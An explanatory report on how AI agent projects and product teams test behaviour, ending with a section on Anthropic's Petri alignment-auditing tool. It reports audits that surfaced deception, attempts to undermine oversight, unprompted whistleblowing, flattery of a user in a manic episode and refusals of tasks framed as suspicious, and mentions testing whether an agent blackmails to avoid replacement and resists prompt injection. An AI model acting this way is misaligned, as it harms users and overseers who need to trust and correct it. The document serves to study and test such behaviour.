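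The review also used 645,000 hours of processor time to test how much AFL++ had improved over the years. Some techniques helped in particular cases, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. For a project like GStreamer, with two fuzzers and 19% coverage, a few more harnesses would probably help more than a better fuzzing engine.

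## What open-source agent projects test

An AI agent can misbehave even if its scaffold has no bugs that an analyzer or a fuzzer could find. If the model issues a command to delete a customer's backups, a correctly working scaffold will carry it out. Developers need behavioural tests to catch this in advance, including adversarial tests if the agent reads text from strangers. Three groups of researchers have examined public code repositories to see how common such tests are. Most of the projects test the ordinary code around the model, but very few test how the agent responds to attacks.

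### Ten techniques in test code

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) covers two groups of Python projects. Frameworks, such as LangGraph and AutoGen, are libraries for building agents, and applications are programs built with them. In June 2025 the researchers searched GitHub for frameworks and kept 39 with at least 1,000 stars, two contributors and one test file. They then found 7,397 repositories with code that uses these frameworks. After removing copies, one-person projects, brief experiments and projects with fewer than two test files, they had 439 applications.

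The requirement for at least two test files removed 705 of the remaining 1,144 applications (62%). So most of the applications that several people were actively developing had at most one test file, at least when test files are identified by the usual naming convention. The study's other results describe only the 38% that met the requirement.

A test function is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. The researchers randomly sampled 377 of the 15,964 test functions in the frameworks and 382 of the 110,891 in the applications. Two researchers independently sorted 15% of each sample by technique, agreed on a list of categories and sorted the functions again, this time with high agreement. They agreed less on which part of the agent each function tested, and a third researcher settled the differences. A single researcher then identified the tested part in the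 remaining functions.

| Technique | What the test does | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Checks that a definite condition holds | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Parameterized test | Repeats one test with several inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative test | Checks that bad input causes the right error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Test double | Puts a stand-in in place of the model, a database or another service | 23.9% | 20.5% |
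| Membership test | Checks that the output contains a certain item | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Mock assertion | Checks how the program called a stand-in | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Snapshot test | Compares the output with a saved copy | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Value range | Checks that a number lies within limits | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Hyperparameter control | Turns down the model's randomness | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepEval | Has an LLM judge score the output | 0.0% | 1.1% |

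The columns add up to more than 100% because one function can use several techniques. Only hyperparameter control and DeepEval deal specifically with the varying output of language models, and both are very rare.

DeepEval, a testing tool, sends an agent's output to an LLM judge along with written criteria. In one example, an agent looks for a suitable résumé for a job at a particular company. The judge checks that the answer names that company and no other, and the test passes if the judge's score is at least 0.7. A text search could check for the right name, but ordinary code that recognises every wrong one would be much harder to write.

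The 1.1% represents about four of the 382 sampled test functions, so the true share could easily be half or double that. It also measures the share of test functions rather than projects. If every application had 99 ordinary tests and one that used DeepEval, the share would be 1% even though every project used the tool. Ten applications contain about 70% of all the test functions, and Hasan and colleagues sampled each project in proportion to its number of functions, so roughly 270 of the 382 came from those ten and about 115 from the other 429.

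### Why so few tests concern prompts

Hasan and colleagues also recorded what each function tested. Tools, parsers, databases and similar parts accounted for 30% of the functions in frameworks and 39% in applications. The model itself accounted for about 5% in each group, and prompts for about 1%. (The paper's abstract puts tools and workflows together at over 70%. This can't be right for frameworks, since the detailed results give the four most-tested parts a combined 65%.)

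The researchers illustrate the danger with an imaginary home assistant. When a user says "It's too dark to read", the agent turns on the lights. After the provider updates the model, the agent instead asks whether the user would like the reading lamp on. The developer's code hasn't changed, so its tests still pass. A developer could catch the change by checking the agent's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts whenever the model or the agent's own prompt changes.

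But the developer would first have to decide whether asking about the lamp is a fault. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, treats it as an open problem what counts as a regression when a model's output varies anyway, and how much variation to accept. The lack of a clear pass mark may therefore partly explain the lack of prompt tests.

The 1% figure doesn't prove neglect by itself. An application might have a dozen prompts and thousands of functions, so 1% of the tests could be more than the prompts' share of the project. It is more worrying that Hasan and colleagues saw no systematic attempts to reword prompts and check that the agent still behaved properly, or to combine the results of repeated runs.

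### Adversarial tests in eight projects out of 157

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, counted projects instead of test functions. They selected 157 open-source agents that had at least 100 stars in May 2026 and could take actions such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and had to tie every label to something in the repository. A language model helped them find relevant material, and they checked its suggestions by hand. The study did not measure how often two reviewers would independently choose the same label, so it is hard to know how much the counts depend on individual judgement.

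They grouped the tests into four kinds. In the table, a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent will read, and a jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's safety training.

| Kind of test | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 137 (87.3%) | OpenHands, a coding agent, tests whether it cleans up old sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it works |
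| Security or safety | 95 (60.5%) | Browser Use, which controls a web browser, tests whether it blocks forbidden websites |
| Evaluation, benchmark or red-team-like | 78 (49.7%) | Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, tests whether the model picks the expected tools for a task |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak or other adversarial | 8 (5.1%) | oh-my-claudecode, an add-on for a coding agent, tests whether it rejects unsafe file paths when assembling a prompt |

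A project can belong to all four categories. Dai and colleagues treat adversarial tests as a special form of security or red-team testing. The category containing 49.7% of projects includes ordinary measurements of whether an agent completes its tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that half the projects do red teaming. Alibaba's DeepResearch, for example, counts because it has scripts that evaluate how well its agents search the web. Hasan and colleagues looked only in files whose names begin with `test_`, so they may have missed such scripts, which would help explain why they found so few evaluations.

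Even the 5.1% may overstate how many projects test a model's response to an attack. Ordinary code can check whether oh-my-claudecode rejects an unsafe file path, or whether Browser Use blocks a forbidden website, without running a model. These are useful tests of the scaffold's defences, but they don't test the agent's behaviour because the model makes no decision in them.

Dai and colleagues also report that 97.8% of affected projects lack adversarial tests. "Affected" appears to mean the 45 projects in which reviewers recorded a route from untrusted text to an action, 44 of which lack such tests. The reviewers probably missed many other projects with such a route, because 119 of the 157 agents can use a browser. If the figure does refer to those 45, seven of the eight projects with adversarial tests are not among them, which also suggests that the reviewers missed some. The share of all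 projects that have adversarial tests, 5.1%, is easier to interpret.

Of the 148 projects whose agents can run commands on the host computer, 137 (93%) have some form of approval or authorization control. Many developers test that these controls work in simple cases, but few test whether a hostile web page can get the agent to do harm despite them.

A repository also shows only what its owners publish. The sample includes Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, and both companies may run adversarial tests that outsiders can't see. Some companies also rely on human checks. *Characterizing Agents in Production* surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

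### How many faults the tests would catch

A test in a repository may be broken, or nobody may run it. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* by running the tests themselves. They chose ten agents with at least 10,000 stars, a release within the previous 18 months and a test suite that worked on the researchers' computers. These projects are unusually popular and well maintained, so the results probably make agent projects in general look better tested than they are.

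The researchers focused on code that depends on model output. If a model replies with a request to search the web for "weather", the scaffold has to read the reply, find the search tool and give it the word. Every line that uses a value from the reply counts, even if the value has passed through other parts of the program first. The researchers wrote an analyzer to find these lines by following model output through the code, much as Zoncolan follows outsiders' data through Facebook's website. On average, 22% of an agent's lines depended on model output, and the tests ran only 44% of those lines.

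Running a line is not the same as checking it. The mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that make at least one test fail. Suppose a scaffold contains this code:

```python
if call.tool in allowed_tools:
    run(call)
```

A mutation tool might change `in` to `not in`, so that the agent runs only the tools it is supposed to refuse. One test could supply a made-up model reply that requests a forbidden tool and check that nothing runs. This test would catch the fault because it would pass on the original code and fail on the altered code. A test that supplied the same reply but checked only that the program doesn't crash would also run the first line, but it would pass on both versions and miss the fault.

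The average mutation score was 33.6%, so tests missed about two-thirds of the planted faults. Roughly 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the change. A perfect score isn't a sensible target, because some planted changes, like many of those at Google, aren't worth writing a test for.

The averages hide very large differences:

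| Agent | Main use | Model-dependent lines run by tests | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Interactive coding | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Interactive coding | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General tasks | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 55% | 42% |
| Aider | Interactive coding | 54% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 45% | 24% |
| Browser Use | Controlling a browser | 28% | 25% |
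| PR-Agent | Reviewing code | 27% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Writing research reports | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 4% |

Xiong and colleagues' figures suggest that these projects are thinly tested throughout, though the team concludes more narrowly that developers pay too little attention to code that depends on the model. The tests ran 49% of all lines, not much more than the 44% for model-dependent lines. By branches (the possible outcomes of each decision in the code), coverage was slightly higher for model-dependent code, at 41% against 37% for the whole project.

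### The 122 bugs

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code that existing tests miss. The main difficulty is inventing model replies that the scaffold could actually receive, so HarnessTester gives the language model guidance on how the scaffold's parts exchange data and lets it look up the relevant definitions.

The researchers applied the tool to 100 functions in each of 11 codebases and inspected every failed test by hand. For OpenHands, which its developers had recently split into several components, they tested the two core ones. They found 122 bugs, 34 already known and 88 new. Even Kimi Code, the best-tested agent, had three new ones.

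One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of the agent's actions. The code removed a secret from a list but not from a list inside another list. The generated test put `token-123` in an inner list and saved the record, and the saved file still contained it. This is a safety problem in ordinary code, and a test can expose it without running a real model.

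The project that owns Roo Code had closed its repository to new reports, so the researchers could report only 77 of the 88 new bugs. Developers confirmed 69 of these (90%) and had fixed or were fixing 64 (83%). These rates are similar to the fix rates for Infer's review comments and for OSS-Fuzz. Agent developers also seem willing to act on a bug report if somebody else has found and checked the bug.

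That checking could be substantial. Xiong and colleagues don't say how many failed tests they rejected along the way, so we can't tell from the 122 bugs how many false alarms a developer would see. In a separate trial on 250 old bugs, HarnessTester seemed to detect 50, but 7 of these were false. The researchers had told it where each bug was and had automatically kept only tests that failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. A developer looking for unknown bugs would have neither advantage. HarnessTester missed 83% of the 250 bugs, though the best general-purpose test generators found only two.

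### Do developers choose these tests because they are easy?

The tests developers do write are mostly fast and exact, and they work with the programs that already run a project's other tests. To get exact results, developers often replace the model with a stand-in that gives a fixed reply, sometimes one recorded from a real model. All ten of the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied do this extensively, and they cite the same finding from *Tangent*, a 2026 study of agent applications by Pan, Stennett and colleagues. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, advises developers to use stand-ins for quick tests of small parts. It treats tests with real network calls and evaluations of the agent's behaviour as separate kinds.

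A test with an LLM judge is slower and can be expensive, and its result can vary. Hasan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a leading model cost nearly $79 per 1,000 judgements. At that price, judging ten trials of each of 20 scenarios would cost about $16 for every code change, excluding the agent's own runs. They suggest running such tests overnight so that developers don't have to wait. But Facebook's developers ignored Infer's nightly list, so someone would still need to act on the results of an overnight test.

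All this fits the idea that developers adopt tools whose design suits their work, but it doesn't show that speed and exactness cause the adoption. DeepEval is a partial test of whether fitting into existing tests is enough. Developers can call it from an ordinary test function, as in the résumé example, but it is still rare, so a good fit is evidently not enough. Hyperparameter control is also rare, even though a developer can turn down a model's randomness with a single setting. This mostly reflects how rarely tests call a real model, since a test that uses a stand-in has no randomness to turn down. The rarity of hyperparameter control is therefore weaker evidence against the idea than it first appears.

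Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points from the model-dependent code of the ten agents they studied. Existing tests tried every outcome for half of the 30 decisions that enforced a policy, such as whether to allow an action. They did so for 38% of decisions about tool calls and 14% of decisions about coordinating the agent's work. Policies and tool calls have clearly defined inputs, while testing coordination requires recreating a long series of earlier steps. Since all the decisions come from the same ten projects, differences between projects are less likely to explain the gap. But developers may also test policies and tool calls more because they consider them more important.

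Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that produce realistic model replies, imitate whole conversations and stand in for outside services, so each new test needs little extra work. OpenClaw also has many stand-ins, but its developers set them up more or less case by case, and its mutation score is 53% compared with Kimi Code's 71%. The helpers probably make testing easier, but the difference in scores could also have other causes. A team that cares about testing is more likely to write such helpers, and OpenClaw has five times as much code.

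Behavioural tests may be rare for other reasons. DeepEval is fairly new, and counts of a project's tests include old ones that may not reflect its developers' current habits. Framework developers may leave behavioural tests to the people who build particular agents. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers may not know about the newer techniques or may find them hard to learn, and they call for interviews to find out. None of the three studies recorded whether a manager, customer or law required any of the tests, so they can't separate the effect of design from that of outside pressure.

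An experiment could do more, for example by giving some teams faster or more exact behavioural tests and comparing how much these and other teams use behavioural tests. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a suitable method that records each step an agent takes, sets the model's replies in advance and checks the record automatically. Its case studies report faster diagnosis of faults and higher test coverage, but the evidence is qualitative. The paper acknowledges that a large comparison of development with and without the method is still needed.

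## Product teams: evaluation results that lead to no change

*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Researchers have to ask developers about this because a repository shows which tests a project has, but not what its developers do when a test goes badly.

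The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The participants worked in organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500, on products such as a chatbot for training support, a legal research tool and a system that summarises clinical conversations. Most built on an existing model accessed through an API. They mainly evaluated quality, such as whether answers were correct, useful or in the right tone, and safety came up less often.

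The researchers sorted what these people did into ten practices:

| Practice | What it involves | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Checking by eye | Trying the product informally and judging whether the output seems right | 12 |
| User feedback | Collecting ratings or watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert review | Having lawyers, designers or other specialists judge the output | 15 |
| Automated tests | Scoring output with standard metrics or an LLM judge | 13 |
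| Extracting criteria | Turning a vague goal such as "useful" into something they can check | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking measures they can explain and act on | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | Turning one-off checks into a standing set of tests | 11 |
| Agreeing on terms | Settling what the team is trying to measure | 13 |
| Documenting | Recording methods and test data for later projects | 6 |
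| Arguing for evaluation | Winning time, money and early involvement | 10 |

Thirteen participants had tried automated tests, but only three used an LLM judge, and nobody ran a full public benchmark on a product. One participant called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Most participants building reusable tools had made less progress than they wanted, so routine use was probably rare. This fits the small number of behavioural tests in public repositories.

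### Why a bad result is hard to act on

Van der Maden and colleagues call the difficulty the "results-actionability gap" and give two causes. One is that the result is ambiguous. The team behind the training chatbot showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this but accepted her judgement. They could have shortened the replies, rewritten the chatbot's persona, changed the instructions about tone or reorganised the conversation, but they couldn't tell from her comment which to choose.

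The other cause is that a failure can be hard to trace. Many products answer questions from a collection of documents. A search step (retrieval) picks out some passages, a prompt tells the model how to use them, and the model writes the answer. If the answer is wrong, the search may have missed the right passage, the prompt may have been unclear, or the model may have ignored both. The score could be equally low in all three cases. One participant said an evaluation score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to improve without knowing what had caused it. By contrast, a static analyzer's warning includes a line number, and many of Google's review comments come with a suggested fix.

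According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), developers testing AI agents may be unable to tell whether a failed test reflects a real defect, chance variation in the model's output or a condition in the test environment. They would need to record or replay the random parts of a run to find out, and current testing frameworks offer little support for this.

The gap that Van der Maden and colleagues present as a new finding had appeared in earlier work. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Microsoft engineer whose team had no data scientist and didn't know what was going wrong or how to fix it.

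The problem is widespread among the people interviewed (17 out of 19), but this figure doesn't measure how often they leave a result unused. The interviewees described their own work, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favours people who already care about evaluation.

### A groundedness score of 0.5

One participant worked on governance at a large company that makes case-management software. Her colleagues all talked about evaluating the product but meant different things by it. The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. She called a meeting to sort this out, and they settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer is based on the documents the customer provided. The product managers found it the easiest measure to understand, and she said it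 was the one her colleagues were "rejecting the least".

An AI engineer asked the developers what the team would do if the score came out at 0.5, and they did not want to answer. She kept pushing for a plan, but the best reply she got was "we'll monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. She concluded that they were collecting data without a plan and might ignore it if they didn't like it.

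Better diagnosis would not have solved this problem, because nobody had decided which scores were unacceptable. The team could have responded to a score of 0.5 without knowing its cause, for example by delaying the release. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) similarly argues that a red-teaming report can reveal unsafe behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Van der Maden and colleagues count the lack of a diagnosis and the lack of an agreement to act as one gap, so their 17 participants may include some who could not find a cause and others whose colleagues had never agreed to act.

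### Tests tied to requirements, and three strategies

Another participant, a data scientist at a large company, had a method that addressed the second problem. He used system-theoretic process analysis, a way of deriving safety requirements from the outcomes a team wants to avoid. For the agent that frees up disk space, it might go like this:

1. The team names an outcome it does not want, such as a customer losing their only backups.
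2. It identifies a hazard that could lead there, such as the agent deleting files without asking.
3. It turns the hazard into a written requirement that the agent must ask before deleting backups.
4. It links at least one test to that requirement.

If the test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken, and the participant said they could then "immediately intervene". The team has also agreed in advance that the behaviour is a fault, whereas the groundedness team had not agreed which scores would count as a fault.

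But the method doesn't identify which component is at fault. The same participant described failures that came from a combination of six parts of a system, and said his team had to develop a separate set of tests to find a likely cause.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three strategies. The first is to plan evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice, and what it could change in response. The second is to keep a shared record of what people observe and try. The team updates the criteria in short weekly meetings, and experts explain why an output is bad instead of only marking it wrong. One team reported saving weeks this way. The third is to change one thing at a time, such as the prompt, and measure the effect before changing anything else.

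Changing one thing at a time is the most direct answer to the tracing problem, but it needs enough trials to tell a real change from chance. Suppose a product passes 5 of 10 trials, the team edits the prompt, and it then passes 7 of 10. If the true pass rate stayed at 50%, a rise of two or more passes would still happen about a quarter of the time. The approach can also miss a fault that goes away only when the team changes two components together. The researchers drew the strategies from teams that seemed to be doing well and from earlier work, and did not test whether other teams could close the gap by adopting them.

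### Is checking by eye good enough?

Practitioners often call an informal check by eye a "vibe check". Researchers disagree about whether teams should eventually replace such checks. Zhou and colleagues, who studied text-generation systems before the current wave of products, treated heavy reliance on manual inspection as a problem that better metrics should solve. Nahar and colleagues describe manual judgement as slow and laborious, and many of the remedies they collected at Microsoft standardise or automate it.

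Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these checks are a sound adaptation to open-ended output. There is often no single right answer, users can reasonably disagree, and a general-purpose model may do things that nobody thought to measure. One participant, who worked on voice systems for cars, described sessions in which the model did something only loosely related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, and a test they wrote would have marked it as a failure, but the user was delighted and said the model had done just what they wanted.

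The practitioners interviewed value these checks, and one called them "irreplaceable". But nobody compared the two methods on the same product, so the interviews don't show that people catch more faults this way. The researchers acknowledge that their backgrounds, including human-computer interaction and design, shaped how they interpreted the interviews.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a team has to both discover faults and check, after every later change, that they have not come back. Reading outputs is a good way to discover faults that nobody anticipated, but a poor way to check for their return. Some participants used it only for discovery. One began by prompting the model by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a large set of responses under different settings and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) breaks informal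 checks down into what people choose to test and how they judge the response, then uses that structure in a prototype that automates the checks.

Checking by eye is also likely to miss rare failures, which often matter most for safety. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, a person who looks at 20 runs has an 82% chance of never seeing it.

### How common human checking is

Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878. Of the 332 who responded, 182 answered the part about language models. In that part, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, and 36.3% said that their teams lacked proper or consistent evaluation. The response rate was below 3%, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for Microsoft as a whole. Van der Maden and colleagues misquote both findings, saying that 76.6% of teams' effort goes to manual testing and that 36.3% of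 teams have proper evaluation.

About half of respondents (50.6%) had used an LLM judge, but only 29.6% had automated their evaluations to run on a schedule. These figures include everyone who had tried a technique, even those who did not find it useful, so they don't measure routine use. Nearly two-thirds (65.6%) agreed that evaluations using language models are unreliable and often need several attempts to tell a real issue from a random one.

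Some engineers also misread the results. One interviewee said that these engineers expect every case to pass, as in an ordinary software test, whereas 63 failures on a benchmark may simply show the system's limits. The interviewee's view may be reasonable for a quality benchmark, but it doesn't specify how many failures would be too many.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at agents, using 20 interview case studies and 306 survey responses collected between April and November 2025, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. The paper reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. However, respondents could choose several methods (52% chose LLM judges and 42% chose fixed rules), so the figure shows how many teams use human evaluation, not how many rely on it most. Only 31 people answered the question,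 23 of whom chose human evaluation, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 57% to 86%.

"Human evaluation" here includes approving an agent's actions while it is in use. At one company, an agent recommends how to handle a technical incident and an engineer carries out the recommendation. This approval step can prevent harm, but it doesn't test a new version, and the engineer has to repeat it for every action. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and trials comparing two versions on real users.

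Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. However, Machine Learning Times, a trade publication, reports a survey in which about two-thirds of enterprises already let low-risk agents go into use without human review or were preparing to do so within a year. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. This second-hand summary is weak evidence, but if the figures are roughly right, many companies are removing human review before they fully trust the automated evaluation replacing it.

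LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* gives a higher figure for testing, with 52.4% of organisations running evaluations on test sets before deployment. Among those with agents in production, 94% had some way to monitor them. LangChain sells testing and monitoring tools, and its respondents may be unusually interested in such tools. Its figures, like those of Pan and colleagues, do not separate safety tests from quality tests.

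### Late results and missing owners

Even a clear finding can come too late in development to be acted on. The data scientist who linked tests to requirements said that when his team reported problems near the end of development, colleagues replied that they were "pushing it live" and would deal with it later. The team was then left with known issues that nobody would ever pay to fix. Another participant therefore tried to be present when colleagues first planned a product, so that they would not leave safety until the end.

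Ten of the 19 participants described having to argue for evaluation, and the governance specialist described her work as "95% communication". One participant said that early in a project, user studies mattered only insofar as they helped the project win more funding. This gives a team a reason to look for encouraging results.

Who controls the tests also matters. One Microsoft engineer depended on another team's evaluation infrastructure, which nobody on her own team fully understood. Sometimes the dashboard had no data for the past two weeks, and she had to find someone and prod them to fix it.

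*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a clearer division of work among four practitioners at or with one e-commerce platform. One owns the red-teaming procedures and reports on them to senior managers. Another tracks findings through tickets and quarterly reports, and a third grades the severity of reported failures against company policy. This division makes someone responsible for following up each finding. But Facebook's developers ignored Infer's reports when they arrived as tickets, so whoever tracks a finding also needs the authority to get it fixed.

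### What carries over to safety

The safety study most similar to these interviews is about red teaming in China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people, including company testers, contractors and university researchers. Eleven described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described it happening just before release.

One tester's team attacked a weather-prediction product and found that it could pause the sensors connected to the AI system. The team also generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought these might make good social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to repair it.

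This result was clear and easy to trace. The obstacle was the cost of repair, one of six reasons Google gives for why tools are ignored. Another tester recalled his boss hinting that they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Better test output would not have removed any of these obstacles.

Pressure from inside a company can also encourage safety testing. At Microsoft, a Deployment Safety Board must approve every feature that uses a language model before release, and teams must apply again after a significant change such as a new model. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 55.9% of respondents reported safety evaluation, 59.8% security evaluation and 48% red teaming, all well above the 29.6% who ran scheduled evaluations. This is consistent with the board's requirement driving safety testing, although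 the survey did not examine the cause. Some respondents who did not report these tests may have left them to specialists or not yet released anything. One team had moved its red-team tests into the tool it already used for quality tests, because it generally needed both before a release.

Optional help achieved less at the organisation described in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). ("RAI" is responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and safety.) A governance team coached developers and gave them templates for assessing risks, but the developers largely ignored the templates. One said she would use them only if the company made them mandatory.

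The broader research is more mixed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. But fairness testing, mostly improvised in the early studies, was an established procedure at many companies in studies published after 2023. For some developers it was a habit, especially where their employer supported it. Only two of the studies included a controlled experiment, so the review can't establish how much of the change was due to better tools and how much to company policy.

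Ambiguity should be less of a problem for safety tests that ordinary code can check, such as whether an agent sent an email, than for judgements about whether a reply is manipulative or demeaning. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, who said it is hard to get people to agree when rating such qualities and doubted how well benchmark results apply to products in use. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia and Oguine, 2026) reports that 22 interviewees who create or evaluate red-teaming data tended to overlook the context of use and the particular users. A product team may reasonably wonder whether a failure on such data would affect its customers.

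Tracing a failure can also matter less for safety, because a team can sometimes prevent the harm without finding the cause. If an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, its developers may not know whether the model or the prompt caused the failure, but they can stop the agent from sending email. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had limited their agents to reading data, and three ran them in isolated or simulated environments. Such limits make an agent less capable, and they don't prevent harm from what it says.

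## Petri: an alignment auditing tool and its users

Writing a behavioural test by hand takes a lot of work. To test whether an agent would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, a researcher has to invent a company, write its emails, build the agent's tools, run the agent and read the transcripts. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which automates most of these steps. It is a tool for alignment auditing, which means searching a model's behaviour for signs that it deceives people, resists control or otherwise departs from what its developers intended.

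### From a paragraph to a score

A Petri audit uses three language models. The target is the model under test, the auditor runs the scenario, and the judge scores the transcript. The researcher provides a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of what to test.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, gives the example of a seed called `manic_episode_sycophancy`. As the name suggests, it concerns flattery of a user in a manic episode. An audit could go like this (the steps are Petri's, but the conversation is hypothetical):

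1. The auditor reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes a system prompt that makes the target a general assistant, and invents a user who has not slept for three days and wants to put all his savings into a new business.
2. The auditor sends the user's first message, and the target replies.
3. The auditor continues as the user, perhaps complaining that his family doesn't understand his vision. If the target urges him to rest and see a doctor, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. By default, an audit lasts at most 30 turns.
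4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. If the target praised the plan and called sleep a waste of time, it might get 8 for unprompted sycophancy and 7 for "concerning" behaviour.
5. The researcher opens the transcript, reads the cited messages and decides whether the scores are fair.

If the target is an agent, the auditor also invents its tools and their results. In the earlier example of an agent freeing up disk space, the auditor would write the list of folders the agent sees. The agent could then "delete" a customer's backups without putting any real files at risk, but the test would depend on how believably the auditor simulates the computer.

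Rolling back makes the results harder to count. Suppose a target behaves well in the first two versions of a conversation and badly in the third. It misbehaved in the last version and in at least one version, but in only 33% of versions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, therefore reports all three measures.

AISI also developed Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework on which Petri runs. Inspect provides the functions that most model tests share: connecting to different companies' models, running test cases, saving logs and displaying transcripts. Petri adds the auditor, the seeds and the judge's scoring instructions. People who already use Inspect, including those at AISI, can start an audit with the familiar `inspect eval` command, so Petri fits easily into their existing work.

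### The first results

For the October 2025 release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models. The audits produced cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and help with harmful requests. Overall scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44, where 0 is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the worst.

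Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 came first in the company's own test, which is a reason for caution. The model also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this complicated the comparison. The company called the evaluation "very provisional" because 111 scenarios leave out many situations and the auditor's abilities limit what it can find. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since scenarios with more temptations would raise every model's score.

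### Doubtful alarms

In the whistleblowing tests, the auditor placed the target in a fictional organisation and gave it a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files. Some targets tried to report it without being asked, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

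A judge that flags such a transcript is correct, because the target did try to expose its employer. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current models, which often misunderstand what they see. It is less clear whether the same model would do this in a real company. Anthropic suspects the targets were partly following the patterns of stories, in which a character who finds a secret memo usually acts on it.

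Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the target's freedom to act independently gave the lowest or nearly the lowest whistleblowing score for every model shown, and GPT-5's score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. This result is more useful than the original score because it shows developers something they can change in the agent's instructions.

The auditor can also change a test in ways the researcher didn't intend. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The auditor was instructed to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks look suspicious. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training the model to do students' homework instead of teaching them. The target models sometimes refused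 tasks that they might have accepted in their original form. The team removed that instruction from some scenarios.

Souly and colleagues also checked their judge against human readers. They had written their own judge for sabotage, so the result doesn't apply directly to Petri's standard judge. Theirs flagged some transcripts from the safety research scenarios, and people who read a subset of these found that every flag they checked was false. The team therefore could not have relied on the scores without reading transcripts. The false flags don't make it a bad judge in general, since any flag would be wrong if none of the models attempted sabotage.

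In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested Petri's scores by comparing several small models with versions altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Petri's "concerning" score separated the two groups almost perfectly over ten repeated runs. This was an easy test because the altered models had lost much of their safety training, and the researchers left comparison with human judgement for future work. They also found that only about a third of Petri's 38 dimensions carried much of the information needed to compare models, so users have to choose which ones to rely on.

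### Making the tests harder to recognise

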